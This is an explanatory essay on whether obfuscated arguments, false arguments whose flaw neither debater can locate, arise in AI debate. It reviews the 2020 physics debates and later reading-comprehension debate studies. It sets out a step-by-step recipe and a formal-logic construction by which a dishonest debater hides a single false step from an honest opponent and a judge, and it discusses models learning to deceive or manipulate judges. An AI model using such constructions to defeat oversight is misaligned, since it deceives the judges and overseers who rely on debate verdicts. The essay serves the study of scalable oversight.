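# Do obfuscated arguments arise for realistic questions in AI debate?

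## What is an obfuscated argument, and how is one built?

AI debate is a proposed method of supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily judge for themselves. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which one wins. The verdict serves mainly as a training reward. If honest debaters win more often than dishonest ones, this training should make the systems more likely to give correct answers, including ones the judge could not have worked out alone. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people checking them.

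An obfuscated argument is a false argument that both debaters know is flawed, but in which neither can identify the wrong step. It can make debate fail because the honest debater, who defends the correct answer, has no specific error to show the judge. The dishonest debater, who defends a wrong answer, can rely on an argument in which almost any step the judge checks is true. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, debate cannot work if an honest debater has no efficient reply to arguments made in bad faith. Cryptography provides clean examples of the problem. It is much less clear whether the problem also arises with ordinary questions, such as whether a software change is safe, whether a body of studies supports a treatment, or whether a policy would do what its backers expect.

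### How a debate is supposed to catch a lie

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game, which is zero-sum. Two debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues had some theoretical reasons to believe this, but said that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

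The full case for an answer to a hard question is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies, far too large for a judge to read. A debate follows one path down the tree, and the debaters choose the path. In recursive debate, the form that matters most here, one side supports its claim with several sub-claims. The opponent picks one to dispute, and the first side supports it with sub-claims of its own. This repeats until the judge can check the disputed point directly.

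*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One debater has written a large pull request (a bundle of proposed changes to a program), and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function through that input step by step. The reviewer disputes what an outside library does at one of the steps. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can then look up the version number without having to understand the rest of the code.

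In the debate game Irving and colleagues propose, a debater wins by refuting a single point. They stress that this differs from competitive debating between people, where a speaker loses credit for every point left unanswered. Because one flaw is enough, a short exchange can stand in for a huge argument. In their example, Alice claims to know exactly how many primes there are below some very large number. Bob thinks she is lying, so she must also say how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until the range contains a single number, which the judge tests. For a number *n* bits long, this takes about *n* rounds, although there are 2ⁿ numbers in the range.

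All of this depends on Bob naming the right half. Irving and colleagues proved that debates of this kind can settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE (problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes) in front of a judge with modest computing power. The proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob can count the primes in both halves. A real Bob has no fast way to do that, because the best method they cite takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the number. He may have good reason to think the total is wrong without knowing which half to attack.

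### The conditions

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this gap mattered in practice. While running trial debates between people, they had found fixes for evasive answers and slippery wording, but not for obfuscated arguments. They credit Irving and others with raising the general worry years earlier. They added that in debates conducted in ordinary language, a dishonest debater can often create an obfuscated argument on purpose.

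Their definition has two halves. On the dishonest side, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, and:

- a small number of flawed steps is what makes the argument invalid;
- the argument is too large for anyone to have much chance of hitting a flaw by searching through it;
- neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the best the honest debater can say about any particular step is that it has a small chance of being wrong.

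The other half concerns a true argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is correct, but the argument is long and conjunctive, so it fails if any one step is false. The dishonest debater says that it contains errors but claims not to know where they are. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who vouches for it, and another who insists that it has a flaw but can't point to it.

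Barnes and Christiano also require that the honest debater be unable to convince the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw in the honest argument. This may be because the claim is false, because the honest debater doesn't know whether it is true, or because they know it from long experience that they can't turn into an argument. Without this requirement, the problem goes away, since the judge could treat the opponent's failure to find a flaw as evidence that there is none.

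A debater can know that an answer is wrong without knowing where the argument for it breaks, because experts often know things by a route that has little to do with the argument in front of them. A physicist might see from the conservation of energy that an answer is impossible, yet be no better placed than anyone else to say which of forty claims about forces is false. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in 90% confidence far more often than they could write, in reasonable time, an argument that justifies the same confidence and that a layperson could verify step by step. A judge also cannot dismiss an argument for differing from how the debater really reached the belief, because honest debaters' arguments often differ in this way too when they have to spell out their intuitions for a layperson.

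Two terms from the theory help explain why the definition includes a true argument. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, call a debate protocol (a set of rules for the game) complete if a debater with a true claim can always win by arguing honestly, whatever the opponent does. They call it sound if a debater who opposes a false claim can win with overwhelming probability by arguing honestly, whatever the claim's defender does. Suppose the judge has a long argument and an objection that doesn't identify a specific flaw. If arguments stand until someone finds the flaw, obfuscated arguments win and the protocol is not sound. If such an objection is enough to defeat an argument, a dishonest debater can raise it against any long true argument, and the protocol is not complete. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to give up completeness in a newer protocol designed to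 reduce the problem. Their rules reject even a true argument if the debater can't find a stable version of it, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on very small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims.

Obfuscated arguments also increase the computation that debate requires. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a June 2024 post on the complexity theory of debate, works through a two-level version. With round numbers, suppose an AI system's argument has 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 to spell out for a person. The fully written argument has a million steps. A recursive debate needs only about 2,000, for the original argument and the spelling-out of the one step that the opponent disputes. But if exactly one of the 1,000 steps is wrong and neither debater knows which, the opponent has to go through all of them, which again takes about a million steps. According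 to Barnes and Christiano, if the debaters themselves have to work in polynomial time, debate can establish only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which falls far short of PSPACE. MA covers roughly those conclusions whose entire argument the debaters could write out for a checker.

### RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that such a number is composite (not prime), but nobody knows an efficient way to find the two primes on an ordinary computer. RSA encryption depends on that difficulty.

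The debate is over whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says it does, because it fails a primality test, and backs the test with a two-step proof: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that every number that fails the test is composite. The dishonest debater says it has no such factors, picks a number X, and also argues in two steps: there is no prime factor smaller than X, and there is none larger. X is chosen so that, as far as either debater can tell, these two steps are equally likely to be true.

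The example needs a small correction. RSA-2048 has one prime factor below its square root and one above it, so for some choices of X both steps are false. If the search stops at the square root, which is enough to determine whether any number is prime, then exactly one step is false.

The honest debater knows that one of the two claims must be wrong but cannot say which. Anyone who could reliably tell could factor the number by finding which side the factor is on, splitting that side, and repeating. After roughly a thousand rounds, only the factor would remain. The dishonest debater makes the same complaint in return, saying that the proof of the primality test contains an error at some unknown place. Breaking the two arguments into smaller steps repeats the exchange at each level. One debater asserts a step, and the other says it is probably true but has a small chance of being false. Every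 step of the honest argument is true, and so is nearly every step of the dishonest one, so a judge who samples a few steps from each will see no difference.

Barnes and Christiano do not believe this particular example would trouble a real debate, because the two arguments look nothing alike. A judge can understand that finding a mistake in a proof of moderate length is much easier than factoring a 2,048-bit number, so failing to find a mistake is evidence for the proof, whereas failing to find factors is very little evidence for the other argument. The rules could also forbid arguments that rely on problems of this type. In April 2021 Barnes told Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, much the same, and added that the proof of the primality test would not be very long anyway. But she worried that a debater could get the same effect without cryptography, by making a series of confusing claims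 about physics. Barnes and Christiano also point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, which gives this worry some support.

### The recipe

For questions with no cryptography in them, Barnes and Christiano describe a general procedure:

1. Start with the answer to defend, which may or may not be true.
2. Find a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
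3. Make sure that the sub-claim has some substance, so that assuming it when it is in fact false would help to establish the answer.
4. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
5. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer.

The dishonest debater then treats each resulting claim as a new answer to defend and repeats the process. The 50% in the second step hides the flaw. If the sub-claim had to be false whenever the answer was wrong, the honest debater would know to attack the sub-claim, and if it had to be true, they would know to attack the inference from the sub-claim to the answer. At even odds, knowing that the answer is wrong doesn't help the honest debater choose which of the two to attack.

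Suppose that a web service has slowed down and a debater must defend the false claim that last night's software update was not the cause. The first sub-claim might be that the database was already slower than usual an hour before the update. This is quite likely if the update did not cause the slowdown, and it could easily be true even if the update did. The second sub-claim is that, if the database was already slow, the update did not cause the slowdown. An honest debater who has traced the fault to the update knows that at least one of these sub-claims is false, but knows nothing about the database and so cannot say which. If someone kept logs, the honest debater can check them and end the argument in one round. The dishonest debater therefore needs sub-claims that are relevant to the question and that neither side can easily settle.

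### The version in formal logic

In formal logic one can follow the construction exactly and count the flaws. Write P ⇒ Q for "P implies Q" in the logician's sense, in which the statement is false only when P is true and Q is false. Let F be the false claim that the dishonest debater has to defend. The debater picks some proposition A with an even chance of being true and defends F with two claims:

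- A
- A ⇒ F

Because F is false, exactly one of the statements A and A ⇒ F is false. If A is false, then A ⇒ F is true. If A is true, then A ⇒ F is false, because it has a true premise and a false conclusion.

In the next round the debater has to support whichever claim comes under challenge. To defend A, the debater picks another even-odds proposition B and asserts

- B ⇒ A
- (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

To defend A ⇒ F, the debater does the same with a proposition C. The tree now has four claims at the bottom, its leaves, and again exactly one is false. Which one depends on facts that neither debater knows:

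| The facts | The only false leaf |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | B ⇒ A |
| A false, B false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A true, C true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A true, C false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If the three propositions are independent, each row has a probability of one quarter.

The second-round claims have an awkward form because it keeps the number of false claims from growing. If the debater defended A with B and B ⇒ A, as in the first round, a true A could have a false supporting claim. The debater instead defends A with B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. Both are true whenever A is true. When A is false, exactly one of them is false, because B ⇒ A is then equivalent to "B is false" and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A to "B is true". The first split produces one false claim, and each later split of a false claim produces exactly one false claim below it, so exactly one leaf is false however deep the tree goes.

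Ten levels of splitting give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, leaves. A judge who checks 20 of them at random has a 20/1,024 chance, about 2%, of finding the false one, and would have to check 512 for an even chance. The honest debater cannot improve on this by steering the debate, because following the falsehood down to its leaf means guessing correctly on ten even-odds propositions in a row, a one in 1,024 chance. When the debate reaches a leaf, the dishonest debater calls it certain, while the honest debater has to admit that it is 99.9% likely to be true. The dishonest debater needs only ten propositions for ten rounds, because a recursive debate opens only one branch.

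These numbers depend on the argument being conjunctive, meaning that one false leaf is enough to make the conclusion fail. If a tenth of the leaves had to be false before the conclusion failed, the same 20 checks would find a false one about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that debate can be trusted with an argument only if random probing would expose it if it were wrong, either because the argument is small or because only many errors would make its conclusion fail.

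The logical version leaves out most of what would make such an argument persuasive. B need not be related to A. It could be a statement about some remote digit of pi, and no judge would accept "if that digit is even, the update is innocent" as a step in an argument about software. The third and fourth steps of the recipe, which require the argument to have substance and to sound honest, are meant to fix this, but they come with no proof that a debater can always satisfy them. The derivation does show that the rules of recursive debate alone do not stop the construction. Whether it works on a real question then depends on whether that question offers enough relevant sub-claims at even odds.

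### Failures that resemble it

A judge can reach the wrong verdict for other reasons, and some of them are easy to confuse with obfuscation.

An obfuscated argument is different from a mistake that the honest debater overlooks. A code reviewer who misses a loop that runs one time too many would recognise the error on a second reading, and a more careful reviewer would have caught it on the first. With an obfuscated argument, the honest debater already knows that the answer is wrong and has looked for the flaw without finding it. More skill may not help if the opponent is a copy of the same model, since it can use the same skill to build a larger tree.

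The debaters may also have evidence that the judge lacks. Irving and colleagues suggested experiments in which the debaters know more than the judge, as a substitute for debaters who think better than the judge. In their first experiment, two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, and a third program judged from six of the image's pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. The honest debater in such a game can see the whole image, so it can look for pixels that expose the lie and give the judge the evidence it lacked. In an obfuscated argument, the honest debater doesn't know of any such evidence to show.

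Judge hacking is another distinct problem, in which a debater wins by exploiting a judge's weaknesses, for example with emphatic language. The honest debater may find the flaw, point straight at it, and still lose. Irving and colleagues worried that people rate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, and that a sufficiently capable system might manipulate its judge outright. A better judge would fix judge hacking but not obfuscation, because even a judge who reasoned flawlessly could check only 20 of the 1,024 leaves.

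That last boundary is a little blurred in practice. In the discussion under the *Debate update* post, a reader summarized the finding as a set of flawed arguments that does not look suspicious, and was told in reply that the arguments only need to look unsuspicious to the judge. An expert may sense that something is wrong, perhaps because this way of setting up a problem usually gets messy, but be unable to convey that sense to the judge. A judge with the same experience would share it. Whether an argument counts as obfuscated therefore depends partly on who is judging, and an argument that works on a layperson may not work on a specialist.

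### Three senses of "arise"

Anyone who asks whether obfuscated arguments arise for realistic questions could be asking about construction, about training or about verdicts.

Barnes and Christiano thought, as far as they could tell, that a skilled person who set out to build an obfuscated argument could do so for all the physics questions they had been studying. Barnes told Filan that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" this. They had come up with a number of these arguments and looked them over, and it seemed that someone who practised could get good at building them. She was pessimistic herself, but did not think that other people should necessarily be convinced. Nobody had systematically given the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws.

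A separate question is whether a model rewarded for winning debates starts to produce obfuscated arguments without being asked to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the 2020 work, and they take this as a sign that training could drift towards it in some settings. That is a fairly big inference, because the 2020 debaters were people, who understood what might confuse an opponent, while a model in training will learn whatever tactic wins most easily. If forceful assertion sways the judge, the model may never need anything as elaborate as a tree of even-odds sub-claims. On the other hand, the discussion under the 2020 post raises the possibility that people are not naturally very good at obfuscation and that models would be better.

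Obfuscated arguments harm the training signal only if they make judges decide wrongly more often. A debater might produce them constantly and gain nothing if judges discount long chains of claims that nobody can check. Barnes and Christiano believed, from experience and not from a measured error rate, that the problem had done serious damage in their debates between people. They were less sure about free-text debates with no fixed structure, where a dishonest debater can also be ambiguous, change the subject or wilfully misread the other side, so it is hard to tell how much harm obfuscation adds.

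## What did the 2020 debates about physics problems show?

The first evidence that obfuscated arguments occur outside cryptography comes from debates between people, which a team at OpenAI began running in 2019. *Writeup*, an account of the first six months by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, explains the reasoning with the example of a hired physicist. Someone who pays a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson will get lazy and incorrect answers. But if some set of rules let laypeople reliably reward experts for being right, the same rules might work for training a model that knows more physics than its supervisors, so people could stand in for models in the debates.

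### How the debates worked

Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who did not. One argued honestly for the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They had planned to test statistically whether debate beat a baseline, such as showing the judge a single explanation. They dropped that plan partly because they wanted the advantage of honesty to be obvious to every participant.

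Most of the problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One is about whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team looked for problems that smart, attentive judges often got wrong, that the debaters understood well, and that had no simple, decisive argument for the right answer. A puzzle about slinkies caused trouble because the debaters knew the answer from videos but could not explain it.

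The early debates were exchanges of free text, and the method was unreliable even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question instead.

The team then tried recursive debate. Each side made two to four claims a round, within 250 characters, and the judge decided the debate on the last and narrowest round. This made it harder for debaters to change the subject, but they could still use ambiguous terms. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg displaces more water, so the bath overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together, and the debater chose whichever meaning suited the step being challenged.

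The remedy was cross-examination, which let a debater question a copy of the opponent taken when the opponent made a statement, before it knew which step would be attacked. Nobody can copy a person, so the rules for human debaters used substitutes, such as rewinding the debate when an answer was surprising, or bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020) advertised for dishonest debaters who were "very good at argumentation and deception". It also offered $30 an hour to people who would train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more. The judges came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had five minutes to judge the final round.

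Earlier online judges had often been inattentive or poor at critical reasoning, so Barnes and Christiano introduced a screening test. Judges had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement kept out people who might solve the problem without the debate. If a problem's wording was unclear, the debaters could ask a "question-definer", who did not see the debate and was supposed to know about as much physics as a judge.

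### An early case

The team first encountered an obfuscated argument in 2019, in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes played both sides. She believed that without friction the water must squirt equally far from each pipe, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow in a fluid to lower pressure. It seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure, so its water would go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't point to the faulty step.

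A judge might reasonably have preferred the perpetual-motion argument because it was simpler. Barnes and colleagues acknowledged this but did not want to depend on judges choosing the simpler argument. They wanted each debate to be decided by one very small claim, because they doubted that judges could compare two large arguments in subjects they did not understand.

### One problem, two trees

Barnes and Christiano published dishonest argument trees for three problems, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The track problem appears to be a puzzle that 15ongm posted to a physics forum under the title *conservation of angular momentum energy question*. In the puzzle, a streetcar coasts without friction around a large circular track and then switches to a small one, and the solver has to say whether its speed is now greater, less or unchanged.

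It is unchanged. The rails push the car at right angles to its motion, which turns it but cannot speed it up or slow it down. The tempting answer is that it speeds up, as a spinning skater does when she pulls in her arms. In *linear speed of car coasting on two tracks*, another forum question, a student sets out the energy argument and the skater argument side by side and cannot see why the skater argument fails. It has two steps:

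- The car's angular momentum (its mass times its speed times the radius of its circle) is the same on both tracks.
- A car with the same angular momentum on a smaller circle must be moving faster.

The mistake in the skater argument is the claim that the car's angular momentum stays the same. As the car passes from one curve to the other, the sideways push of the rails changes its angular momentum without changing its speed. The argument may fool a layperson, but it is not obfuscated, because a debater who understands the puzzle can attack the false claim at once.

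The published tree whose dishonest answer is "It speeds up" seems to be for this problem. It also begins with two sub-questions, and the dishonest debater needs the answer "yes" to both. Each has its own sub-questions, and so on. The argument is flawed if the answers at one level don't imply the answer above them, or if a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest alternative. Unlike in the skater argument, the early branches don't show which half of the tree contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it except by looking over every question in the tree.

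A reader commented on the post that, in the debate about the ball on a string, the honest debater had doubted every part of the argument equally, as would someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. If so, the debater's knowledge of physics had not helped them find the error.

For comparison, Barnes and Christiano wrote out part of an honest tree for a problem called "Switch", which is evidently the track problem. A physicist can explain the answer in two or three sentences, but their version for a layperson had around 30 nodes when they had expanded less than half of the tree.

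| | Dishonest tree | Partial honest tree |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | A few, in places neither debater knows | None |
| What the honest debater thinks of a typical step | Probably true, with a small chance of error | True |
| What the dishonest debater maintains | True | Probably true, with a small chance of error |

The two sides barely disagreed at the leaves of the honest tree, where the splitting stops. The largest gap was between about 100% and 96%. Barnes and Christiano noted that a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater on such a leaf, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

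The way they scored probabilities helps explain why the bar is so high. They could not simply reward the debater whose number came closer to what turned out to be true. On a claim that is really 98% likely, a debater who said 99.99% would beat an honest one who said 98% in 98 cases out of 100. So they used a proper scoring rule, under which a debater does best on average by stating their real probability. Rules of this kind can punish misplaced confidence heavily. Suppose that the honest debater says 99.9%, the dishonest debater says 96%, and the judge gives the claim a probability *p*. Under a logarithmic rule, the honest debater has the better expected score only if

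*p* × ln(0.999/0.96) > (1 − *p*) × ln(0.04/0.001)

This requires *p* to be above about 98.9%. A layperson with five minutes to think about a mechanics claim will rarely be that sure, even when it is true.

Small doubts about individual steps also add up. If a finished tree had 30 leaves, each with an independent 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be 29%. The dishonest debater can therefore concede that each step is very likely right and still argue that the conclusion is probably wrong.

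The other honest tree was for the problem "Three bergs". This seems to be the problem that neorich, in *Icebergs in Baths*, took from *Thinking Physics*. Three baths are full to the brim, each with a floating iceberg. One iceberg contains an air bubble, one unfrozen water and one a railway spike. According to the book, only the bath with the spike ends up less than full when the ice melts. The tree had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf on only one branch. Barnes and Christiano remarked that the honest debater would probably lose if the judge ruled on node 9, because whoever wrote it had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia passages were available to quote. The honest debater would have to reorganize that part to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

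### What they claimed, and the marks they rejected

Barnes and Christiano claimed that someone could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, meaning arguments that were, as far as they could tell, indistinguishable from honest ones. They do not say how many debates they ran or how often judges chose the wrong answer.

"All" refers to a small and unusual set of questions, which Barnes's advertisement described as mostly a few of the harder problems from the early part of *Thinking Physics*, along with some puzzles in probability and statistics. The team left out problems with a knock-down argument, on which an honest debater would do best, but it also left out some on which debate should do badly, such as the slinky problem. The result may be quite representative of confusing conceptual puzzles, but it gives no estimate of how common the difficulty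 is among questions in general.

The claim that obfuscated arguments are indistinguishable from sound ones is stronger than the claim that they exist. If obfuscated arguments had a recognizable mark, the rules could require judges to reject them. Barnes and Christiano considered two possible marks.

One idea was that an obfuscated argument differs from the reasoning that led the debater to the belief, but honest arguments often differ from it too. For example, nobody comes to see that the speed stays the same in "Switch" by working through the honest argument tree.

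The other candidate warning sign was that obfuscated arguments are long and conjunctive. Barnes and Christiano rejected it because honest arguments can also have these features, and their evidence was the two partial trees. These show that an honest argument can grow to that size, but not that a better debater would have needed one so large. The trouble with node 9 suggests that at least one of the two arguments was not the best available. If honest debaters could usually find an argument that was short, or that survived a few errors, length would be a useful warning sign.

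A reader proposed letting the honest debater start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but the reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend in a debate. As an example, Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, she might notice that an argument looked fishy because arguments from energy are generally simpler than arguments from forces. In quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like, which is the position a lay judge is in for most debates.

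### Writing the whole argument down

Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge can understand, and read each other's. During the debate, each could quote short passages from the other's text. The honest debater would look for a contradiction or a statement that seemed unsupported, and the dishonest debater would have to answer with the sentences that supported it.

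Barnes and Christiano agreed that this works and said it was close to how they imagined running debate in practice. But it works only when the argument is short enough for the debaters to write down.

The physics problems fall well within this limit. If 30 nodes were less than half of the "Switch" tree, the whole tree had more than 60. If it had 100, a judge who spent five minutes on each could check them all in a little over eight hours, which is a long time for one verdict but possible. The judge would also need to be very accurate, because one who wrongly rejected one true node in every hundred would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one "error" in a sound tree of that size. The physics debates are therefore best seen as a small model of the problem. The more serious worry is about arguments with many thousands of steps, which nobody in these experiments wrote or judged.

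### Was it the format?

Recursive debate narrows attention to one claim at a time, which makes it harder for an honest debater to use arguments about the whole problem. In the two-pipes case, Barnes had a good reason to think the Bernoulli argument was wrong, but that reason concerned the whole problem and did not identify a faulty step. Under the 2019 rules, an argument stood if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. Some of the damage clearly came from that rule, although the opposite rule would have hurt honest debaters instead.

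Barnes and Christiano denied that the problem was just an artifact of the debate structure. They gave one example from a free-text format in which one debater explained and the other asked questions, and two from debates with no fixed structure. They acknowledged that these examples could establish little, because a dishonest debater can also use other tricks in free text.

The examples show that a debater can make an obfuscated argument without a formal tree, but not that such arguments lead judges in free-text debates to more wrong verdicts. The earlier free-text debates don't provide a useful comparison, because they were failing for many other reasons.

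### Was it physics, or the people?

The reader who commented on the ball on a string also wondered whether the finding was unique to physics. The 2020 work leaves this open because all three published trees are about physics. Barnes and colleagues had looked for informal reasoning of this kind because they were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics.

Physics lends itself to obfuscated arguments in one important way, because a debater can use conservation laws to be sure that a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. But the same laws also provide short arguments for the truth, such as the one about perpetual motion. It is hard to say which effect is larger, or whether the balance is similar in other subjects.

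Another reader objected that most bad arguments are not of this type, because people argue most about questions on which their worldviews differ, and they will not agree on whether each step is valid. This may well be true of political and religious disputes, but the people in those disputes sincerely disagree, whereas both debaters in an obfuscated argument know that the conclusion is false.

The most damaging objection is that the participants may not have been the best people to find a subtle error, even though they knew more physics than the judges and had thought about these particular problems. Some of those who took part in many of the debates also helped the team think through its problems, and in the debate about the pipes the same person built the argument and searched it for the flaw. A specialist in fluids might have found the mistake quickly. The argument could still have been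 obfuscated, because that depends on whether a debater as capable as the opponent can find the flaw. But a specialist's quick success would suggest that the difficulty shrinks as debaters learn more about the subject.

The reader asked whether the team had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could answer the arguments. Barnes replied "Not systematically" and said she would be excited to see people try this. If people are naturally poor at obfuscation, as she thought possible, experiments with human debaters would understate the problem, while poor honest debaters would lead them to overstate it. A trial with outside physicists could at least measure the honest side by recording how often they found the false step in trees they had not helped write. Without such a trial, it is unclear whether the published trees contain flaws that equally capable debaters cannot find or only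 flaws that this team missed.

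## Why do reading tests with a hidden passage not show the failure?

For several years after the physics debates, most experiments on debate used reading comprehension questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Its hard questions are those that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to skim the story but that readers with unlimited time got right. Researchers keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assign a debater to each.

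In a hidden-passage task, both debaters can read the whole story, but the judge sees only their arguments and the lines they quote. Software checks the quotations against the text, so a dishonest debater can quote selectively or misread a line, but can't pass off an invented line as genuine.

Reading tests with a hidden passage avoid some of the trouble that the physics team had with its questions. Every question has a known answer, and because the stories are fiction, nobody has to screen out judges who might already know it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges for their opinion before each debate, and 91% of the time the judges gave the two answers close to even odds. The researchers also reported that obfuscated arguments were not "a significant problem in our setting". The strength of that evidence depends on whether such arguments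 could arise in that setting.

### When the judge can skim the story

The first two studies did not hide the story completely. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and one to three quotations. For each question, the 194 online judges had 90 seconds with the story. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments did not clearly help.

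One possible reason was that neither writer had replied to the other. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), therefore added a round of counter-arguments by professional writers. Sixteen judges, chosen for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each decision. With only a mild incentive to abstain if unsure, they chose correctly 74.8% of the time when they had the story and the quotations, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

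### When the judge cannot

Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judge. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The judge could question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as seemed worthwhile, with a small points penalty for each extra round. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues to the judge with no opponent and defends the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

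When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, which is not a statistically detectable difference. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and often repeated lines it had already quoted. It was also bad at lying, since judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one.

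*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes debates between copies of Claude 2 in which each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. As Radhakrishnan trained the debaters to win and the judge to choose correctly, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%.

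The best-known results come from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated for three rounds, with a 900-word limit on the whole transcript. For each argument, the debater produced 16 drafts and a scoring model picked the most persuasive. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. A model judge that could read the story hidden from the other judges was right 92.5% of the time.

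Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The consultancy result may partly reflect a judge that agreed too readily. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the AI judge in what appears to be this study agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that agrees this often can be right at most about 60% of the time when half the consultants are defending wrong answers.

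Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to win two-turn debates against copies of itself. They used a judge that they had trained to be less credulous. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points with debate training, but training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such rise.

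| Study | Experts | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Question and answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2, after training | Claude 2, after training | 77.7% | – | 67.0% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |

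### Quotations do much of the work

Michael and colleagues point to three changes that could explain why debate helped in the later studies and not in the first two: their debates had no fixed length, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not look at the story. The results of Khan and colleagues make the first two explanations less likely. Extra rounds did not make their model judges more accurate, and human judges did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters. The main reason is therefore probably that the judges could not see the story. Debate helps less when the judge can read the text, and in the first two studies, both by Parrish and colleagues, the arguments had no measurable benefit.

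Other results also suggest that judges benefit mainly from seeing the right lines of the story. Parrish and colleagues found that quotations helped judges but arguments did not. Khan and colleagues found that judges were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone, because free prose gave the dishonest debater more room to mislead.

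Arnesen and colleagues tested more directly how much replies help. In their "double consultancy" setup, the judge reads a case for each answer side by side, but neither consultant has seen the other's case. This closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. Most of debate's benefit in their experiment therefore came from having an advocate for each answer, rather than from the advocates' replies to each other.

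An obfuscated argument works by leaving the honest debater with no step to attack. So if judges are nearly as accurate when nobody attacks anything, their accuracy is a poor measure of whether attacks are failing.

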